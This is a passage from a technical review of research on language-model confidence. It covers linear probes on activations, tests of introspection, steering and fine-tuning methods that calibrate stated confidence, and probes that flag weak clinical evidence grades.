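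Villuri and colleagues propose checking a model's logits before concluding that it conceals anything. If the difference between the YES and NO logits ranks the items well but the answers are poor, the cutoff between YES and NO is wrong. If a linear probe ranks the items well and the logits don't, the output misses information that the activations contain. If neither ranks them well, the probe has found no information that the model could be concealing. On their logic task, the probe's advantage over the logits shrank from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 at 8 billion parameters.

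A small gap remained between what a probe could read from the 4-billion-parameter model and what the model answered. A probe trained on other proof patterns was right on 63.4% of the 82 items the model answered wrongly. The 8-billion-parameter model was 84.8% accurate when it could reply freely and 94.3% accurate when the researchers considered only the logits for YES and NO, largely because 113 of its 1,200 free replies contained neither word.

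### Whether the answer can draw on the information

Later layers compute the answer from the activations of earlier ones, so in one sense everything a probe finds there is available to them. But they may not use it, so the fourth premise needs evidence from interventions.

*The Confidence Manifold* provides some evidence of this kind. Pushing Qwen2-7B's activations along the correctness direction lowered its error rate on TruthfulQA from 56% to 52%, and pushing the other way raised it to 61%. Pushing along random directions had almost no effect. The direction can therefore influence answers, but the model still got most questions wrong under the strongest push. The paper also reports that deleting the direction reduces detection to chance, and describes the direction as necessary. This result shows that a probe needs the direction, but it doesn't show whether the model needs it to answer.

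Changing the activation's component along Ding and Zhang's causal direction hardly altered the Yes/No answers. Replacing the entire activation at layer 27 with one from a matched story that agreed with common sense corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. But Qwen2.5-7B has only 28 layers, so by layer 27 the model had almost finished computing its answer to the matched story. We would expect copying that activation to change the answer whether or not the model had hidden knowledge about the original story.

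They also deleted the direction, which made the model's output probabilities for paired questions 96% more alike. They had chosen the direction to capture the largest differences between such pairs, so a large effect is unsurprising. A method designed to remove all linearly readable information about the label made the probabilities only 22% more alike, which suggests that much of the larger effect had little to do with the label.

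A model that could monitor its own activations would be a more promising source of such information, and several studies claim that models can do this. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examines two of the tests. In the first, researchers use a model's activations to compute a label for each sentence, show the model examples of labeled sentences, and ask it to label a new sentence. Earlier studies took success as evidence that the model monitors its activations.

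Singh and colleagues found that classifiers given only the input embeddings predicted labels as well as the model did. One set of labels measured how strongly a model's activations favour a fact it learned in training when the prompt argues against it. For example, the prompt might argue that the capital of France is Rome, when the model learned that it is Paris. Gemma 3 27B predicted the label correctly 48% of the time. A classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome", without the prompt's argument, was right 57% of the time.

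The original labels came from a probe for whether a sentence describes an ethical violation, so a model could predict them by judging the ethics of the sentence. In another check, Singh and colleagues removed this link between label and meaning by training the probe on randomly shuffled labels. The probe's output still depended on the activations, but the two Llama models they tested now did little better than always giving the most common label. The control may be too demanding, since a model could have access to its activations and still be unable to learn an arbitrary direction from a few examples. But it does show that the original success is not evidence of such access.

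The second test adds a vector for a concept to a model's activations and checks whether the model notices an injected "thought". Llama 3.1 70B often reported one. Singh and colleagues then added a condition that left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. The model often reported an injected thought again. When it could choose between a changed prompt, changed activations and no change, its accuracy was near chance, so it may have noticed only that something was odd.

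These results are evidence against models being able to inspect their own states and report on them. They don't show that the information has no effect on ordinary answers. As Singh and colleagues point out, a model also uses its activations when it classifies the sentiment of a review, and that isn't considered introspection. An answer could likewise depend on a signal that the model can't describe.

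The distinction matters most when a researcher asks a model to report its own confidence. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose counting a report as introspection only if the process behind it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their experiments, models reasoning about their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is, could appear to introspect under a looser definition while failing this one.

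### The inference applied to clinical grades

Tayebi Arasteh concludes that models cannot state the evidence grade that their activations encode. The probe did rank the same claims more accurately than the models' written grades. But the study didn't examine the probabilities that the models gave to the four grades, which are more informative than the written grades alone. It also didn't control for output confidence, and a control of that kind removed much of the signal in Carmichael's study.

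The measure from *Inside-Out* would need changes to fill this gap. Its candidate answers differ from question to question, but every clinical claim has the same four possible grades. A model that ranked the grades in the same order for every claim ("low", "moderate", "very low", "high") would have an average K of 0.73 on the test set. A fair comparison requires testing whether the model shifts probability towards higher grades when a claim has stronger evidence.

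The inference fails more clearly because the prompt and most of the probe's labels address different questions. The prompt asked for the strength of the evidence, but those labels are risk-of-bias bands for single trials. Most of the clinical claims also don't contain enough information to determine the answer, whereas the stories given to Ding and Zhang's models did.

Steering along the grade direction had no more effect than steering along random ones, so there is also no evidence that the models' answers draw on the grade signal. The models may still use it, because a model may use several directions together, and Ding and Zhang's attempt to steer along a single direction also failed. But claiming that a model has the grade and cannot report it requires some positive evidence that the grade was available to the answer.

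The most serious failure is that the probe's information could have come from the wording of the claims alone. In *Inside-Out*, word-based classifiers performed at chance, while the probe did better. In the clinical study, a word-based classifier predicted the grades better than the probe did on any of the 22 models. Even a perfect prompt and a successful steering experiment would not fix this, because someone with the text and the training labels could have ranked the claims at least as well without a language model. The study shows that the models' activations preserve wording that predicts the labels, and that the models did not use it to reproduce those labels when asked, but it does not show that they know how strong the evidence is.

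## Bringing stated confidence closer to the internal signal

A probe often predicts whether an answer is right better than the model's stated confidence does, so it can be useful even if it doesn't prove that the model contains information missing from its output. Researchers have tried to pass the probe's estimate on to readers in three ways. They steer the model's activations while it states its confidence, train it to state a different number, or leave it unchanged and show readers the probe's output.

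### Steering the stated number

Miao and Ungar use their accuracy probe to estimate how often the model would solve a problem. They correct this estimate with isotonic regression, which maps probe outputs to the accuracy observed on separate validation problems and never assigns a lower accuracy to a higher output. They then steer the model towards stating the corrected estimate as its confidence.

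The model then gets a prompt that asks only for a confidence rating. To choose the steering strength, Miao and Ungar tried 41 values between −2 and 2 on validation problems and recorded the average rating at each. They then used these averages to estimate the strength needed for any target rating. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a strength of −0.50 gave an average rating of 29 on mathematics problems and −0.25 gave 37, so a target of 35 needs a strength of about −0.32. The model rates each problem 50 times at the chosen strength, and the average is its final stated confidence.

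The table gives the results on mathematics problems, in percentage points. The average error is the mean gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy on each problem.

| Model | Calibration error, unsteered | Calibration error, steered | Average error, unsteered | Average error, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 20.2 | 10.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 40.0 | 9.3 |
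| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 36.9 | 11.8 |

These gains are large, but the design makes them likely. The targets come from a probe trained to predict accuracy and recalibrated on similar problems, so any rating that matches its target will be fairly well calibrated. The comparison leaves out the recalibrated probe output, which a program could print beside the answer without steering the model. Steering will usually add some error to that output, because it uses a single curve for every problem and some ratings respond to it more strongly than others.

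The measures in the table also don't isolate ranking, so they don't show how well the steered ratings separate easy problems from hard ones.

Miao and Ungar use a separate prompt for the confidence rating because steering a model while it also solved the problem made its solutions less accurate. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) describes a way to do both in one run. The model writes an answer and then says whether it is confident. On the tokens between the two, a probe at a middle layer estimates the chance that a confident answer is wrong, and the method adjusts attention only in later layers so that it doesn't change the activations the probe reads.

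Miao and Ungar report calibration gains only for mathematics, so it is unclear how well the two-stage method would work in other subjects. Their steering vector from mathematics problems also affected ratings on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. As the steering strength increased from −0.75 to 0.75, Llama's average rating rose from 4 to 76, but Qwen's rose only from 58 to 69. Steering within that range could not bring Qwen's average rating down to a target of 20.

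### Steering hedges and evidence grades

Ji and colleagues steered how much the model hedged its answers, instead of a stated confidence number. On short answers, this reduced confident hallucinations by about 30% on average, such as from 20 confident false answers per 100 questions to 14. A false answer no longer counts as a confident hallucination once it is hedged, so the model may not have made fewer errors. The change still helps readers, as long as the model doesn't also hedge many of its correct answers.

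They also found that the mismatch between hedging and semantic uncertainty predicted hallucinations better than semantic uncertainty alone. A firmly worded answer is suspect when the model's sampled answers to the same question disagree.

In both studies, the researchers derived the steering direction from the behaviour they wanted to change, either high and low ratings or hedged and unhedged answers. Tayebi Arasteh ran a harder test, using a direction fitted to evidence grades instead and checking whether adding it changed how certain a model sounds. The experiment added the direction at the last token of each claim, at strengths from −1 to 1, and measured stated certainty from the probabilities of certainty words. It repeated the test with three random directions for comparison.

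In six models, steering along the grade direction affected certainty no more than steering along random directions. The slope of certainty against steering strength was higher for the grade direction in only three models, and on average it was 0.456 lower than for the random directions (p = 0.393).

The outcome measure limits what this null result can show, because a model that detects weak evidence could be quite certain that the evidence is weak. Measuring how steering changes the probabilities of the four grades would have tested the link more directly.

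### Training on the share of correct answers

Training changes the model's weights, so the model can state a better confidence number without a probe. Cacioli tried this with Gemma 3 4B and preregistered the plan, including the results that would end the project. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. For each question, Cacioli turned the number of correct answers into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten, and trained the model to write its most frequent answer followed by the target. The training used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each weight matrix W and learns a correction BA to add to it, where B and A are thin matrices with relatively few entries.

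The target, which Cacioli calls self-consistency, is the model's accuracy over repeated attempts. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times gets a target of 5%, even though its answers are perfectly consistent. The method therefore needs an answer key for the training questions.

Under the plan, training used only questions for which the model's most frequent answer was correct, to avoid training it on errors. This left 1,107 questions, and the model had answered 963 of them (87%) correctly all ten times. With so many targets of 95%, training put little pressure on the model to learn when to write anything else. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, its accuracy on new questions fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the registered rules required stopping.

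In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on shuffled targets reached only 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets and not from practice with the format. However, the model now stated almost only 5% or 95% confidence. Its answers were right 77.1% of the time when it stated 95% and 22.3% of the time when it stated 5%, for a calibration error of about 0.18.

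The accuracy loss remained, at 49.7%. Accuracy had fallen just as far with the filter, so the added wrong answers were probably not the main cause. The improvement in confidence also transferred only partly to MMLU, which was not in the training data. The AUROC there rose from 0.535 to 0.616.

### Training on a probe's scores

Another paper by Cacioli, *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), takes the confidence targets from a linear probe. In seven of eight models, probes separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88, while the models' stated confidence averaged about 95% to 99%. A probe's score can take any value between 0 and 1, so it can provide the intermediate targets that were scarce in the Gemma experiment.

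Cacioli's probe-based method focuses on separating right answers from wrong ones. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, aimed at calibration in two models that reason before they answer. Their probe reads the activation at the last token before the answer. Each model wrote 20 responses to every trivia question in the training set, giving its reasoning and a stated confidence each time. The researchers replaced the stated confidence with the probe's score wherever it appeared. For example, Qwen3-14B named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The right answer is Glasgow, and the probe's score lowered the confidence only to 66.

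A second language model filtered out responses whose wording no longer fitted the new number. Xi and colleagues then trained the base version of the model on 10,000 of the edited responses. The table shows calibration errors for Qwen3-14B on trivia questions and three other sets of factual questions.

| Stated confidence | Trivia | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 |
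| Original numbers, rescaled to fit trivia | 0.013 | 0.274 |
| After training on the original numbers | 0.159 | 0.522 |
| After training on the share of correct samples | 0.093 | 0.227 |
| After training on the probe's scores | 0.024 | 0.113 |

Rescaling the original numbers was enough to get good calibration on familiar questions. On the other datasets, which are a harder test, the probe's scores had a clear advantage. Ranking also improved there, with average AUROC rising from 0.715 to 0.783.

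Surprisingly, the probe's scores worked better than the share of correct samples, even though the share is the closer estimate of the model's accuracy on the training questions. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to reproduce the probe's scores because they depend on information in its activations. The share of correct samples also varies for reasons that the activations don't encode, and the model can only memorise that variation. To test this, they combined the ranking from one set of labels with the values from the other. Training on the probe's ranking with the sample shares' values gave a calibration error of 0.145 on the other datasets, while training on the probe's values with the sample shares' ranking gave 0.233. The advantage therefore comes mainly from the probe's ranking.

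The probe mostly detects which questions a model can answer. Its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers to the same question was only 0.650 for Qwen. Xi and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice test, in which the model sometimes chose the same wrong answer however they ordered the options. Every source of confidence, including the probe and the trained models, gave those wrong answers an average score of at least 0.65.

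### Accuracy near the training data, concentration elsewhere

Repeated wrong answers also reveal what other trained models have learned. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. They defined accuracy as the probability that the original model gives to the correct option, and compared the predictions with how concentrated the model's answers are:

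C = 1 − H / ln M,

where H is the entropy of the probabilities for the options and M is the number of options. C is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three 0.01. Its accuracy on that question is 0.01, but C is 0.88.

The average correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of training because the trained models gave their estimates through an added linear readout rather than in text.

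On medical topics absent from training, Qwen3.5-9B's estimates correlated at 0.94 with concentration and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, they correlated at 0.84 with concentration and 0.99 with accuracy. The arithmetic test problems were new, but their difficulty fell between that of problems in the training set. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the models' estimates tracked concentration more closely than accuracy.

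They conclude that a model learns how well it does on particular kinds of questions and relies on how concentrated its answers are when a question is unfamiliar. The estimates moved from accuracy towards concentration as test questions became less similar to the training questions (a correlation of 0.49 with distance). Some of that trend may reflect the difference between arithmetic and the other subjects, since arithmetic problems are very similar to one another.

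A competent model's concentrated answers are usually right, so concentration is often a good guide to correctness. It fails when a model has learned a falsehood well. On the medical questions, many of the estimates were far too high when Qwen3.5-9B consistently chose a wrong option, and none fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess.

### Showing the reader the probe's output

A probe can also give readers a second estimate of confidence without changing the model's answers. Sarfati and colleagues trained a forecasting probe that had about half the calibration error of the model's stated probabilities. When the model gave a forecast a probability of 0.93, it was right only 70% of the time, so a reader could benefit from seeing the probe's estimate as well.

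Tayebi Arasteh trained a probe to flag clinical claims graded low or very low. Across the 22 models, its median AUROC was 69.2 and its median accuracy was 70.6%. But 2,255 of the 3,093 test claims (72.9%) have one of those grades, so flagging every claim would be slightly more accurate than using the median probe.

Precision, the share of flagged claims that are weak, is a better measure of what the flag adds. Flagging claims at random gives a precision of 72.9%. The probe's precision, averaged over thresholds from strict to loose, was 83.9%, or 11 percentage points higher.

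The AUROC also allows a rough estimate of how much the probe would help a reviewer with limited time, assuming that the scores of weak and stronger claims follow normal distributions with equal spread. If the probe flagged the 30% of claims with the highest scores, about 810 of the roughly 928 flagged claims (87%) would be weak, compared with about 677 in a random selection of the same size. About two-thirds of the unflagged claims would still be weak, so a reader couldn't treat the absence of a flag as a sign of good evidence.

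These precision figures depend heavily on the dataset, because Tayebi Arasteh's grading puts three-quarters of the Trialstreamer claims in the two weakest grades by design. If only 30% of the claims were weak, the estimated precision at the same threshold would fall to about 52%.

The flag could help someone decide which claims to check first, if the labels are good enough for that. But it doesn't require a language model. Tayebi Arasteh notes that a simple text classifier does about as well, as we would expect, since the signal comes mostly from wording.

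### Calibrated numbers and faithful reports

A model's stated confidence faithfully reports an internal state if that state produces the number, so that the number changes when the state does. A method can calibrate stated confidence without making it faithful.

*Rewarding Doubt* (2026), for example, trains models with a reward based on the logarithmic scoring rule. Under this rule, a model that states a confidence of p scores ln p if its answer is right and ln(1 − p) if it is wrong. If it is right with probability q, its expected score is

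q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

which is highest at p = q. For q = 0.7, stating 0.95 scores −0.93 on average, while stating 0.7 scores −0.61. The rule rewards any method of predicting errors, including memorising which topics the model tends to get wrong. An outside observer with the model's test results could do the same.

The other methods also leave a gap between the stated number and the model's own state. In Miao and Ungar's method, an external program reads the probe and chooses the push needed to produce the desired rating. Yax and colleagues' trained networks could no longer answer questions, so their estimates described the original models. Xi and colleagues trained a base model to reproduce scores from a probe on a different version of that model. The trained model's numbers resemble those scores, but that doesn't show that they depend on its own assessment of an answer.

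A report can also be faithful without being calibrated. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) train models to add hedges that match how much their answers vary, without changing the answers. Under that standard, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time should state it without a hedge. The lack of a hedge would accurately describe the model's behaviour but mislead a reader who wants to know whether the answer is right.

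Researchers could test whether a model's stated confidence is faithful by teaching it the answers to questions it used to get wrong, without training it further on confidence. Its stated confidence on those questions should rise if it depends on the model's current state, but stay low if the model has only memorised that such questions are hard.

Reporting the internal signal faithfully would be of limited use for evidence grades until researchers find a better signal. A model trained to state the scores from Tayebi Arasteh's probe might match the labels more often than it does now, but its grades would still mostly reflect how the claims are worded.
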